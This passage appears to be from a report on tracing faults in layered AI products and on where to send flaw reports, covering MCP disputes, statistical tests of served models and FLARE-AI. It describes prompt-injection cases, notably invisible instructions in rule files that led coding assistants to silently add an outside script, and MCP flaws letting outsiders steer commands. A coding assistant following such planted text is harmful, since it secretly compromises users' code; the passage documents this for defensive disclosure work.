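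The point about trust seems right, since an SDK cannot decide which input is safe. But the SDK could still require developers to declare that outsiders may influence the command, as OX's flag would. The objection about broken uses applies much more to lists than to a flag. A compulsory flag would stop existing applications from working until their developers added it, but the maintainers accepted larger disruption in July, when they removed the protocol's sessions and opening handshake.

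Repairing applications one at a time can work if somebody contacts each developer. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) describes a different weakness, which lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses the outsider chooses. According to the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital agency and an Indonesian city each fixed it in their own MCP servers. But the same work has to be repeated for every product, as with the vulnerable Android apps that CERT/CC dealt with.

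Under the MCP project's procedure, maintainers who receive a report about one official SDK check whether the others have the same flaw, so that they can publish the fixes together. The procedure doesn't cover applications built on the SDKs, so OX had to approach their developers separately.

Some of the companies OX approached use MCP in tools that other developers build on. OX's list of rejected reports includes LangChain's MCP adapter and toolkits from Amazon and NVIDIA. One reason vendors gave was that their code was only the transport layer, and that the developers using it were liable for their own security. A company that finds a flaw in a component may have a legal duty to notify the component's maker, but in this case the maker already knew.

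On this evidence, both repairs make sense. The SDKs could require the flag, while each application decides whom to trust and runs the program in a sandbox, as the project's guidance already recommends. The project may move in this direction, since its Security Interest Group's remit includes isolating local servers and coordinating security defaults across the SDKs.

### Poisoned rule files and the user's duty to check

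Makers of coding assistants have in turn passed responsibility to the user. OX found that Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot all ask for at least one confirmation before the model edits the MCP settings file, so their makers don't consider this a vulnerability. Windsurf asked for none and was the only coding assistant in OX's research to receive a CVE. OX objects that users of the other products may approve an edit without knowing what it contains.

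Cursor and GitHub had already taken this position in 2025, in a dispute over *rule files*. These are shared text files that tell a coding assistant how to write code for a project, such as which style to follow. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes how researchers at Pillar Security hid instructions in a rule file using characters that models can read but people cannot see. When the researchers asked for a simple web page, the assistant added a script from an outside address without mentioning it. A poisoned file affects everyone who works on the project and often remains in copies of it.

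Pillar reported this to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and it maintained that position on 8 March after Pillar had sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub received the report on 12 March and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

The companies' argument was reasonable for the added script, which was visible in the finished code, where a careful programmer could have noticed it. But Pillar found that the hidden characters in the rule file were also invisible on the GitHub page where developers review proposed changes, so even a careful reviewer could approve a poisoned file. Holding users responsible for a check is reasonable only if the product shows them what they need to see. Delimarsky applies the same principle to MCP by requiring the full command on the screen,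 but concedes that users may approve malicious commands anyway. This is probably a serious limitation, since Claude Code users approve nearly every permission request.

On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden text. Karliner presents this as a response to Pillar's research, and the timing fits. GitHub could add the warning without accepting that Copilot was at fault, and the warning also helps people who use other assistants. It does not help someone who gets a rule file elsewhere and opens it in an editor without such a warning.

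## Tests that tell the layers apart

In the arguments over MCP and rule files, the two sides largely agreed on how the attacks worked but disagreed about who should act. In most of the other cases, someone first had to find the faulty layer, usually by changing one part of the product, keeping the rest the same, and checking whether the failure went away.

| Case | Test that located the fault | Where it pointed | Who could run it |
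|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 at Microsoft, 2023 | None published; the same prompts in each product would have helped | Unresolved | Anyone, except for the filter logs |
| ChatGPT's blocked names, 2024 | The same names in the app and the API | A filter | Anyone |
| DeepSeek's refusals, 2025 | R1's weights, run without DeepSeek's filters | The weights, as well as a filter | Anyone with enough hardware |
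| Grok's Nazi posts, July 2025 | Removing instructions selectively | Instructions added by application code | xAI |
| Claude's compiler bug, 2025 | The same code on two kinds of chip | The serving stack | Anthropic |
| Kimi K2 on vLLM, 2025 | Preparing the model's input outside vLLM | How vLLM used the chat template | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Claude's file tool, 2025 | Uploading a file with another account's key | A network rule in the application | Anyone with two accounts |
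| Claude Code's word limit, 2026 | Removing prompt lines under two model versions | The system prompt | Anthropic |
| MCP, 2026 | Following outside input to the startup command | Applications; the SDKs' share is disputed | Anyone able to read the code |

Outsiders could run more of these tests than one might expect. The exceptions involved instructions or machines that no user can see.

### Six tests, cheapest first

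The easiest test is to repeat the request in a new conversation, with memory and web search switched off. If the failure comes back every time, the likely causes are a fixed rule, a wrong setting or a strong tendency in the weights. If it comes and goes, the cause may be random token sampling or a difference between servers. The test can't identify the layer by itself, because guardrails can also act intermittently, as the output filters on Chinese chatbots did. The fault may also change between tries, as it could in Claude Code in spring 2026.

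Setting the randomness to zero doesn't make a model fully repeatable. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. At that setting, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs and gave a score in the others. The study also shows why testers should read the individual answers as well as the average. Grok 4.1 Fast's web version averaged 5.5, but thirteen of its fifteen answers were 0 and the other two were 40 and 42.

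The next test is to switch surfaces, usually from the chat app to the API. A failure that occurs only in the app points to the app's system prompt, filters or other software. If the failure occurs on both surfaces, that points to something they share, most likely the weights or the serving stack.

Ordinary differences between surfaces can look like faults, though. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the web interface and the API. They turned off personalisation, used a fresh browser profile for each trial, and submitted each question on both surfaces within seconds of each other. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. On one common-sense test, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT. A gap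 of a few points is therefore probably normal. A name that always fails in the app and never through the API is much stronger evidence of a fault.

Testing only the API can also make the app look less safe than it is. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API.

If several companies serve the model, the tester can repeat the test on different hosts. A failure on only one host suggests that the cause is that host's settings, filters or software. A failure on all of them suggests the weights, but it could also come from something the hosts share, such as the developer's chat template or a fault in vLLM. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts can also differ in the variants they offer and in how much text the model can take in.

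Small differences in the answers mean little here. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 queries to several hosts and to their own copies of two models, always taking the most likely token. The hosts' outputs never matched the local ones exactly. The tester has to compare failure rates instead, and even those can depend on the inference engine. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), the success rate of jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points across six engines running identical weights of a small distilled DeepSeek model. Querying each host directly also helps. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter because its scores differed from those of the developers' own APIs by up to 10 points.

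API users can write their own system prompt, so they can add a suspect line and see whether the failure appears. If it does, the line is at least part of the cause. If it doesn't, the line is not enough by itself, though it may still contribute to the failure when combined with text the tester hasn't seen. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts, calls them the main control available to product teams and notes that companies rarely publish them.

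Wang and colleagues tried to work around this by adding publicly circulated copies of the prompts to their API requests for five systems. The average gap between app and API, ignoring direction, barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. But the added prompts made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's. The real prompts may still cause the gap, because the copies may have been incomplete or out of date.

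Some APIs offer older versions of a model, which can be compared with the new one. If the failure appears only with the new version and everything else is the same, the new weights contributed to it. If both versions fail, either the cause is in another layer or the older model had the same weakness. This test is hard to run in an app, where the company may change the system prompt and the model on the same day, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7.

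A product can also change while the model's name stays the same. Around the start of November 2025, Grok 4's web version gave the ethnonationalist claim scores from 10 to 92. By 8–11 November, its scores had settled at about 71. The average score through the API was 24.8 both times. On 7 November, Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation. The steady API score suggests the change was outside the weights, if the web version and the API used the same weights.

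The last test, running open weights locally, takes the most work but reveals the most about the weights. If the failure persists without the vendor's prompt or filters, the weights can produce it on their own. If it disappears, another layer was probably involved. Testing a distilled model in place of the original or mishandling the chat template can give misleading results, as the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 cases show.

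### When two layers cause one failure

These tests change one thing at a time, which can mislead when two layers cause a failure together. Suppose a company releases new weights and a new system prompt on the same day, and the failure rate rises from 1% to 20%. Its engineers test all four combinations of old and new weights and prompts. The table compares the results they might get if the two changes interact with those they might get if the prompt alone is at fault.

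| Weights | Prompt | Failures if the changes interact | Failures if the prompt alone is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 1% | 1% |
| New | Old | 1% | 1% |
| Old | New | 1% | 20% |
| New | New | 20% | 20% |

In the interaction case, restoring either the old prompt or the old weights cuts failures to 1%, so two engineers who each try one of these fixes will blame different layers. Both experiments are sound, but neither layer is the sole cause, because each change is harmless without the other. For the same reason, there is no natural way to divide the extra 19 points between them.

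With the new weights, the system fails 20% of the time under the new prompt and 1% under the old one, whether the prompt alone is at fault or the two changes interact. An engineer can distinguish these cases by testing the old weights with the new prompt. That combination fails 20% of the time if the prompt alone is at fault and 1% of the time if the changes interact.

Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it tested Claude Code's word limit on two versions of Opus. Outsiders can fill in all four rows if they know both prompts and the provider still offers the old model through its API. If the failure rates are as far apart as 1% and 20%, about 40 runs of each combination would normally be enough.

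### How many tries are enough

Most real differences are smaller and take more runs to detect. Suppose a request fails 10% of the time in an app and 2% of the time through the API. Someone who tries it 20 times in the app has a 12% chance of seeing no failures, and could easily conclude that the app is fine.

Researchers usually plan for a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). If the two failure rates are *p* and *q*, the approximate number of runs needed on each surface is:

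*n* = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

The 7.84 comes from the chosen significance and power. For rates of 10% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0196) / 0.0064, or about 134. A slightly more careful version gives 137, so 140 runs on each surface is a sensible target.

The number of runs needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If a change to a coding assistant lowered its success rate from 80% to 77%, a tester would need about 2,900 runs of each version to detect the drop reliably. Few users could show such a drop from their own experience, even if they were right that the product had become worse.

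Testers may miss a rare fault entirely. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, the chance of hitting it at least once in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. A clean run of 100 is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The tester would need about 373 tries to have a 95% chance of hitting the fault.

Sticky routing makes even this too optimistic, because the tries are no longer independent. In the extreme case, a router chooses a server for the first message and keeps the whole conversation there. If someone sends 100 messages in that conversation, there is a 0.8% chance that all of them reach the faulty server and a 99.2% chance that none do. They learn hardly more about the routing than they would from one message. The remedy is to start new conversations, preferably from several accounts and at different times of day.

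Running several tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing is wrong and someone makes six independent comparisons at 5% significance, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will appear to show a difference. A surprising result is worth repeating with fresh runs before reporting it.

### Statistical tests of a model's identity

Counting failures works when the tester already knows what a failure looks like. Researchers have also developed more general tests that check whether an API is serving the model it advertises.

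*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. The test then compares pairs of answers by counting the positions where their tokens match.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the API, but an answer from the trusted copy and one from the API match at only 9. The measure of difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It would be about 0 if both sets came from the same model. To check whether the 6 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and sees how often the result is 6 or more.

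In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each one company's API for one of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, and the paper discloses the connection.

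Like a low score on Moonshot's verifier, such a difference doesn't show what caused it. For example, Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than those from Meta's weights, but either altered weights or a different sampling setting could cause that.

Cai and colleagues found that the test could also miss substitutions. When a quantized copy supplied a fifth of the answers, the test detected the substitution barely more often than it would raise a false alarm. A provider could therefore send some traffic to a cheaper copy without much risk of detection. Asking the model for its name was no more reliable, because other models usually passed this check when a system prompt told them they were Llama. Zhang and colleagues, who used the 2024 test on unofficial resellers, warn that passing it does not certify that an API is serving the right model.

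Some providers might also recognise an audit and answer it with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to prevent this by avoiding specially constructed queries. Its test ranks each of the API's answers among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

Other successors monitor one API over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the probabilities the API reports for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training. Checking an API every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the 2024 test.

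The researchers monitored 189 endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method needs probabilities that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter reported, and it cannot tell whether a detected change is in the weights, the system prompt or the servers.

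Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe a test that doesn't need access to probabilities. They look for short inputs for which the model makes two tokens almost equally likely to come next. Even with randomness set to zero, such an input sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that the same token appears every time. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

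This kind of drift differs from fraud. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider may consider its model unchanged even though the configuration differs from the one someone evaluated a month earlier.

To identify models, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared 165 of them by the single tokens they tend to produce. Its error rate was below 11% with eight probes, or roughly a hundred short queries. It also found that one company's own-brand flagship model was statistically indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies models by their choice of tools, which suits agent products that show tool calls but hide the reasoning.

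Resellers remain difficult to check. According to *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), audits based on overall benchmark scores cannot measure what share of requests a reseller sends to another model. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) considers a dishonest reseller that trains a weaker model specifically to pass identity tests.

In tracing a fault, these tests are most useful for showing that a product changed on a particular day, which may support users who say it got worse. Someone still has to vary the layers to find out what changed.

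### What outsiders cannot settle

Collecting more answers from a single endpoint doesn't remove this limit. A travel assistant might recommend hotel A 80% of the time and hotel B 20% of the time. Its developer may have trained the weights to do that, or the weights may favour the hotels equally while the serving software multiplies A's probability by 1.6 and B's by 0.4. Users would get answers with the same frequencies either way.

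Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves a general version of this. An adjustment in the serving software can produce any set of token probabilities exactly, as long as the set includes only tokens the original model could produce. The argument applies to a tester who sees only one system's outputs. A second surface, another host or a local copy of the weights can help distinguish the layers, because it gives the tester a comparison in which some of them differ.

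For closed models, those comparisons are never fully controlled. The app may add a prompt and filters that the tester can't remove, and the provider may update the app during the test. The app may also run a different version of the model from the one in the API. Wang and colleagues could only match each app to the closest model in the provider's documentation, which they treat as a central limitation of their study.

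Terms of service may also forbid the browser automation that large tests of an app require. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries in any three hours. At that rate, a tester could do 140 runs in an afternoon, but 2,900 would take about two and a half days of continuous testing, which would be impractical without automation.

Providers could make some of this checkable. Cai and colleagues suggest running models inside secure hardware that can certify which weights and software it used. In their test of a small Llama model with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced output by less than 3%. But the provider would have to offer this, and the certificate would cover only the layers inside the secure hardware.

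Until then, some facts about a failure are available only from the records of whoever runs each layer:

- the complete text that reached the model, including anything the application's code added to it
- the version of the weights and the server that handled the request
- the model's draft answer, and which filter, if any, blocked or changed it
- the settings in force at the time, and when someone last changed them
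- the tool calls that the application ran, and the account whose key each one used
- how many other users had the same failure

When several companies build a product together, it may be that none of them has all of these records. A cloud host may have a record of which server produced a response but not of what the application did with it. Records may also be missing, or privacy rules may restrict who can read them, as they did at Anthropic in 2025.

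## Where to send a report when the layer is uncertain

An outsider who has run every available test may still not know which layer failed. They must nevertheless choose where to send the report, and most channels work best for people who already know who is responsible for the flaw.

### What vendors' policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) give the broadest picture of these channels in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. They identified 264 companies from lists of AI products in nine categories by the market research firm Gartner. For each company, they looked for a disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, which websites use to publish security contacts. They found a policy or at least a contact for 168 companies, and found no public channel for the other 96 (36%).

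Only 18% of the companies addressed AI explicitly. Another 45% (115 of 264, which is nearer 44%) had a reporting channel but did not mention AI vulnerabilities. A company that doesn't mention AI may still accept reports about it. The policy for the code editor Cursor doesn't mention AI, yet the company has patched a flaw that let planted instructions run an attacker's code. And 49 of the 115 companies take reports through platforms that have added AI categories to their own forms. But a researcher can't know in advance whether one of these companies will accept a report.

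Piao and colleagues found AI disclosure programmes at 48% of model providers and 17% of other AI vendors. They suggest the gap may exist because a flaw in an application can lie in a model that the application's maker doesn't control. The gap is unhelpful to someone who can't locate a fault, because the only part of the product they can name is the application, and its maker is less likely to have a programme.

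The situation is probably worse at ordinary businesses. The study excluded companies that merely put an AI chatbot on their website, so it would not have included the shoe shop.

Policies are also more likely to cover flaws that break a familiar security rule. They put 91% of the flaws they described by effect on the system, such as access to another customer's data, in scope. Content problems, such as toxic or false statements, made up 41% of the public incidents in the study, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of them as vulnerabilities. The 41% may be too high, since the incidents came from a database that relies heavily on news coverage, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

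### What the forms leave out

Even if a reporter finds a channel, its form may not ask for the details that would help locate the fault. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security coordinators, incident databases and others. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe.

The shortest form had seven fields and the longest had 53. Most forms had no separate fields for the model's version or the access channel, which matter for both finding and repairing the faulty layer. If a developer knows a failure happened in another company's product and not through its own API, it can start by asking what that company added.

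Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included a question about whether the flaw was already public or soon would be. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared them with competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

Many of the AI researchers interviewed didn't know that these reporting channels existed. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes the usual alternatives as emailing the developer privately or complaining publicly on social media, neither of which ensures that the flaw is fixed.

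### The model provider or the deployer first

In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), engineers at the software company Red Hat, ask anyone reporting a security problem to disclose it "first and foremost to the model provider", which would assess it and arrange a CVE identifier. The paper is mainly about models that anyone can download.

Biased or harmful output, which they call a safety hazard, would also go to the model's maker, but a neutral committee would then give each accepted hazard a public identifier, and a panel would settle disputes between reporters and makers. They also suggest a standard notice telling everyone who uses the model whether the hazard affects their use.

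This rule works best when the fault is in weights that many companies use, because one report reaches the party that can retrain the model and warn those companies. The warning is especially important for a downloadable model, because each host has to replace its own copy.

The main weakness is that the provider may not be able to reproduce a fault that depends on somebody else's product. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that flaws tend to appear in the way a model is used. In their example, a model that can produce unsafe images poses no such problem in an application that never asks it for images. Conversely, a model that behaves well alone may fail when given a deployer's instructions. Their definition of an AI vulnerability also excludes the software that runs the model, which the existing CVE process covers. A reporter would therefore have to rule out a fault in that software before choosing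 a route, which took an engineer a lot of debugging in the case of Kimi K2.

The alternative is to send the report to the deployer first. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors run a disclosure programme and forward relevant reports to the model provider. Vendors that won't do this should say which AI services they use and direct researchers to those suppliers' policies.

A reporter who knows only a brand name can reasonably start with the deployer. The deployer knows its suppliers and can read its own system prompt. It can often stop the harm quickly by changing the prompt or switching off a feature, even if the cause is elsewhere.

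The weakness of sending a report to the deployer first is that any further step depends on the deployer forwarding it. A deployer that has protected its own customers has little reason to spend time helping a supplier's other customers. Microsoft's security desk, for instance, left Shane Jones to contact OpenAI about DALL-E 3 himself. A duty to forward would be more effective with a deadline and a requirement to tell the reporter who received the report. The deployer should also forward the original evidence, because a summary such as "the model gave a bad answer" would omit details the next company needs.

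A weaker version of this rule is to name the supplier and leave the rest to the reporter. The reporter then knows who the supplier is, but still has to decide whether the supplier is at fault.

### How FLARE-AI sends one report to many recipients

A reporter can avoid choosing by telling everyone who might be affected. FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, is meant to make this practical. It works in four steps:

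1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question ends the submission and brings up guidance on whom to tell, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.
2. The form shows only the questions that fit those answers. Six fields are compulsory, and the longest version has 30.
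3. The software turns the answers into a structured file that other organisations' systems can read, and can convert it into the formats that some of them already use.
4. It suggests recipients, based on the products and type of flaw in the report. The reporter decides which of them to include, or downloads the file and sends it independently. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

The system works best for flaws that affect many models, such as a jailbreak that succeeds against several developers' products. Each developer then has something to fix, and none has to rely on a competitor to report the flaw to them.

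*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described FLARE-AI, at its launch on 1 July 2026, as a demo that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file for the reporter to send. Security researchers had tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which led to many changes in the form. The team had not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs.

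The software has a larger limitation with products that have several makers. When a report names a model, the software adds that model's developer to the list. A reporter who doesn't know the model can choose "unknown", but then the software can't look up the developer. Even with the right name, it could not identify the cloud host or the supplier of a filter. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave supply-chain flaws for future work. These flaws can spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's API, which is how most startups use a model.

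The form asks what was responsible for the flaw, such as the training data or the system prompt. Some of the academics consulted about the form pointed out that an outsider may have no way of knowing. They suggested making such questions optional and asking for the reporter's best assessment. That seems right, since a confident guess about the layer could send a report to the wrong team.

### A coordinator

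The remaining option is to let a coordinator decide who needs to know. CERT/CC does this for software, and FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's online case management system. According to Carnegie Mellon University, specialists from CERT/CC and its parent institute's AI Security Incident Response Team review each report that FLARE-AI sends through VINCE. If they think a report warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build other firms' components into their own products). They can also issue CVE identifiers and publish notes about the flaw.

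A coordinator is most useful in cases like the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dispute, where many companies had the same flaw and disagreed about who should fix it.

Coordinators' main weakness is limited capacity. At a July 2026 conference on AI, people who handle software vulnerabilities reported that their workloads had grown sharply and were hard to sustain, and that automation had brought only limited relief (CVE Program, *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes*, 2026). Some reports may also fall outside a coordinator's scope. The survey by Longpre and colleagues classes CERT/CC's form as one for vulnerabilities, so a harmful answer that involves no attacker may not qualify.

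In 2025, 34 authors proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would accept reports of a wider range of AI flaws. As Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the center would pass each report to the parties the flaw affected, including data providers, model developers, hosting services, app developers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the date of public disclosure and handle companies' requests for more time.

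They concede that finding all these parties would be difficult, because companies often build models into their products without telling the public. Like FLARE-AI's software, a central body would often not know which model a product uses. But its staff could ask the deployer, and a company may be more willing to answer a trusted coordinator than a stranger. Appel told Stanford HAI that the team was discussing a pilot with partners. FLARE-AI has since provided the standard form and begun to provide the routing, but its software doesn't keep reports, so it can't negotiate a publication date.

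In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Fox (2026), who co-wrote the Red Hat proposal, argues more generally for keeping people in charge. Fox writes that disclosure still needs a process based on human trust, even though AI finds vulnerabilities quickly.

The US government has also set up a clearinghouse, but it is for sharing and patching software flaws that AI has discovered, mostly in ordinary programs (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought that the government had oversold the scheme, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

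### The costs of telling many parties

Each extra recipient makes a report more likely to leak before the repair is ready. If each one had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with three recipients and about 22% with twelve. The 2% is invented, and real recipients differ greatly.

Longpre and colleagues recognise that collecting reports about unrepaired flaws in one place would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not storing the reports, but each recipient still has its own copy.

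OpenAI has taken a more restrictive approach to ordinary software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reported that the company published a five-stage plan after AI-assisted audits found serious flaws in the programming language PHP. Under the plan, a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, whereas FLARE-AI gives that choice to the reporter. Maintainers usually know better who depends on their code, so their control makes sense once someone has identified the faulty component. Until then, it isn't clear which maintainers should decide.

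Duplicate reports also create extra work. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In his October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, he said that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that duplicates arrive because several people run the same AI tools on the same code.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that filing the same report by hand with a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Automatic routing might save the reporter that day, but if each organisation took a day to assess the report, they would spend twelve working days on it in total. That work is worthwhile if all twelve have the flaw, because each would have to investigate anyway, but most of it is wasted if the fault is in one layer of one product.

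Security researchers who tried FLARE-AI worried that reports differing only slightly in their prompts could flood it, so they suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings. Coordinators wanted a field for listing everyone who already had the report.

A list of recipients won't stop them from waiting for one another, and might even encourage it. A deployer that sees the model developer's name on the list may expect the developer to release new weights, while the developer assumes that the deployer will add a filter. Both expectations are reasonable, but the flaw remains while each waits for the other. The reporter can make this less likely by giving each recipient a specific task and asking one of them to take charge.

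### A worked report: medical advice from a bank

In a hypothetical case, a bank's app has an assistant that answers questions about accounts. The bank wrote the system prompt, another company trained the model, and a cloud host runs it and supplies a filter. A customer asking about a payment to a pharmacy mentions missing a dose of heart medicine. The assistant says it is safe to take a double dose next time, which could be dangerous.

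A researcher hears about this and asks the same question in 20 new conversations, without using any real patient's details. The assistant gives the dangerous advice in six of them. With so few tries, the true rate could be from about 12% to 54%, but even 12% would be alarming.

The researcher can't get much further. The bank's privacy notice names the cloud host but not the model, so there is no API to compare with the app. The bank's prompt may not limit the assistant to banking, the host's filter may ignore medical questions, the host's servers may have a wrong setting, or the model may give this advice wherever people use it.

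If the researcher followed the Red Hat proposal, they would not know whom to contact. Even if they guessed the developer correctly, its staff might try the question without the bank's prompt and see a sensible answer. The proposal also says that a developer is likely to reject a report about a use outside the model's stated purpose, and many developers would exclude medical advice from that purpose.

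FLARE-AI would accept the report but could not identify the developer with the model marked "unknown", and its recipients are unlikely to include a bank. CERT/CC might decline a case that involves no attacker, and it could not change the assistant even if it accepted the case.

The bank can change the assistant the same day. It could switch the assistant off, or tell it to answer medical questions only by referring the customer to a doctor or pharmacist, and check that the instruction works. The bank also knows who the host and the developer are. The deployer-first rule therefore fits this case best, as long as the researcher doesn't rely on the bank to forward the report.

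| Order | Recipient | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| First, the same day | The bank, through its security contact and its complaints desk | Stop the medical answers, keep the logs, forward the report and name the developer |
| Second, within a few days | The cloud host, directly | Check the filter and server settings, and pass the report to the developer if the bank has not |
| Second, as soon as the researcher knows its name | The model developer | Try the question with and without the bank's prompt |
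| Only if needed | CERT/CC | Help if the bank doesn't answer, or if other companies' assistants fail in the same way |
| Not at all | Other model developers, Gold Eagle, and bounty programmes that exclude content problems | Nothing, unless new tests point to them |

Writing to the host directly adds one recipient, in case the bank fixes its own app without telling anyone. The host may refuse to tell an outsider which model its customer uses, but it can still forward the report. The report doesn't go to other developers because the researcher has no evidence about their models, but they should receive it too if the same question produced the same advice in their products.

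Longpre and Appel recommend that a flaw report identify the system, give the time of the failure, explain how to reproduce it and name the policy it violates. For bad outputs, they also want a measure of how often the failure occurs. Together with the gaps that the survey found, this suggests the following contents for the bank report:

- the name and version of the app, the country, and the model and host as far as the researcher knows them, with "unknown" where they don't
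- the date and time of each conversation, and any conversation number the app displays, so that each company can find its own records
- the exact question, the full answer, and what a safe answer would have said
- the count, which is 6 dangerous answers in 20 new conversations
- the other tests the researcher ran, and those they could not run
- which layers might be responsible, clearly marked as a guess
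- whether anyone is known to have followed the advice
- any published policy that the answer breaks
- everyone who has received the report, and the task each has been given
- whether the problem is public, and when the researcher intends to publish

The researcher should leave out the original customer's name and medical details. If the bank needs them to find the conversation, it can ask the customer.

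How long to wait before publishing depends on who could use the information. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reserves the term "security vulnerability" for flaws that malicious people could exploit to cause concrete harm and that have a feasible technical fix. It gives developers advance notice of these, as in ordinary software security. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour, including those that affect users' wellbeing, in a separate category called "behavioural flaws".

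The bank's problem looks like a behavioural flaw. Knowing that the assistant gives bad medical advice is of little use to an attacker but lets customers ignore the advice. If the bank did nothing for several days, the researcher would have good reason to warn the public without waiting for the developer to retrain the model.

That would change if the researcher found that a stranger could trigger the advice, for example by hiding instructions in a payment's reference text. A public description would then show people how to harm a particular customer. The researcher should still tell the bank first, but should keep the method private, remove it from any copy of the report whose recipient doesn't need it, and bring in CERT/CC much sooner.

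## Who answers for a fault in a shared product

The researcher in the bank example can give each company a task, but the companies still have to settle who does the work and who pays if a customer is harmed. An industry group has proposed a way to divide the work. Who pays depends on the law, which is changing quickly in both the EU and the United States.

### One accountable party per component

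The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that writes security guidance, approved its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* on 26 May 2026. The framework divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model provider. Each layer has several components, and each component should have exactly one accountable party. That party answers for the result even if someone else does the work.

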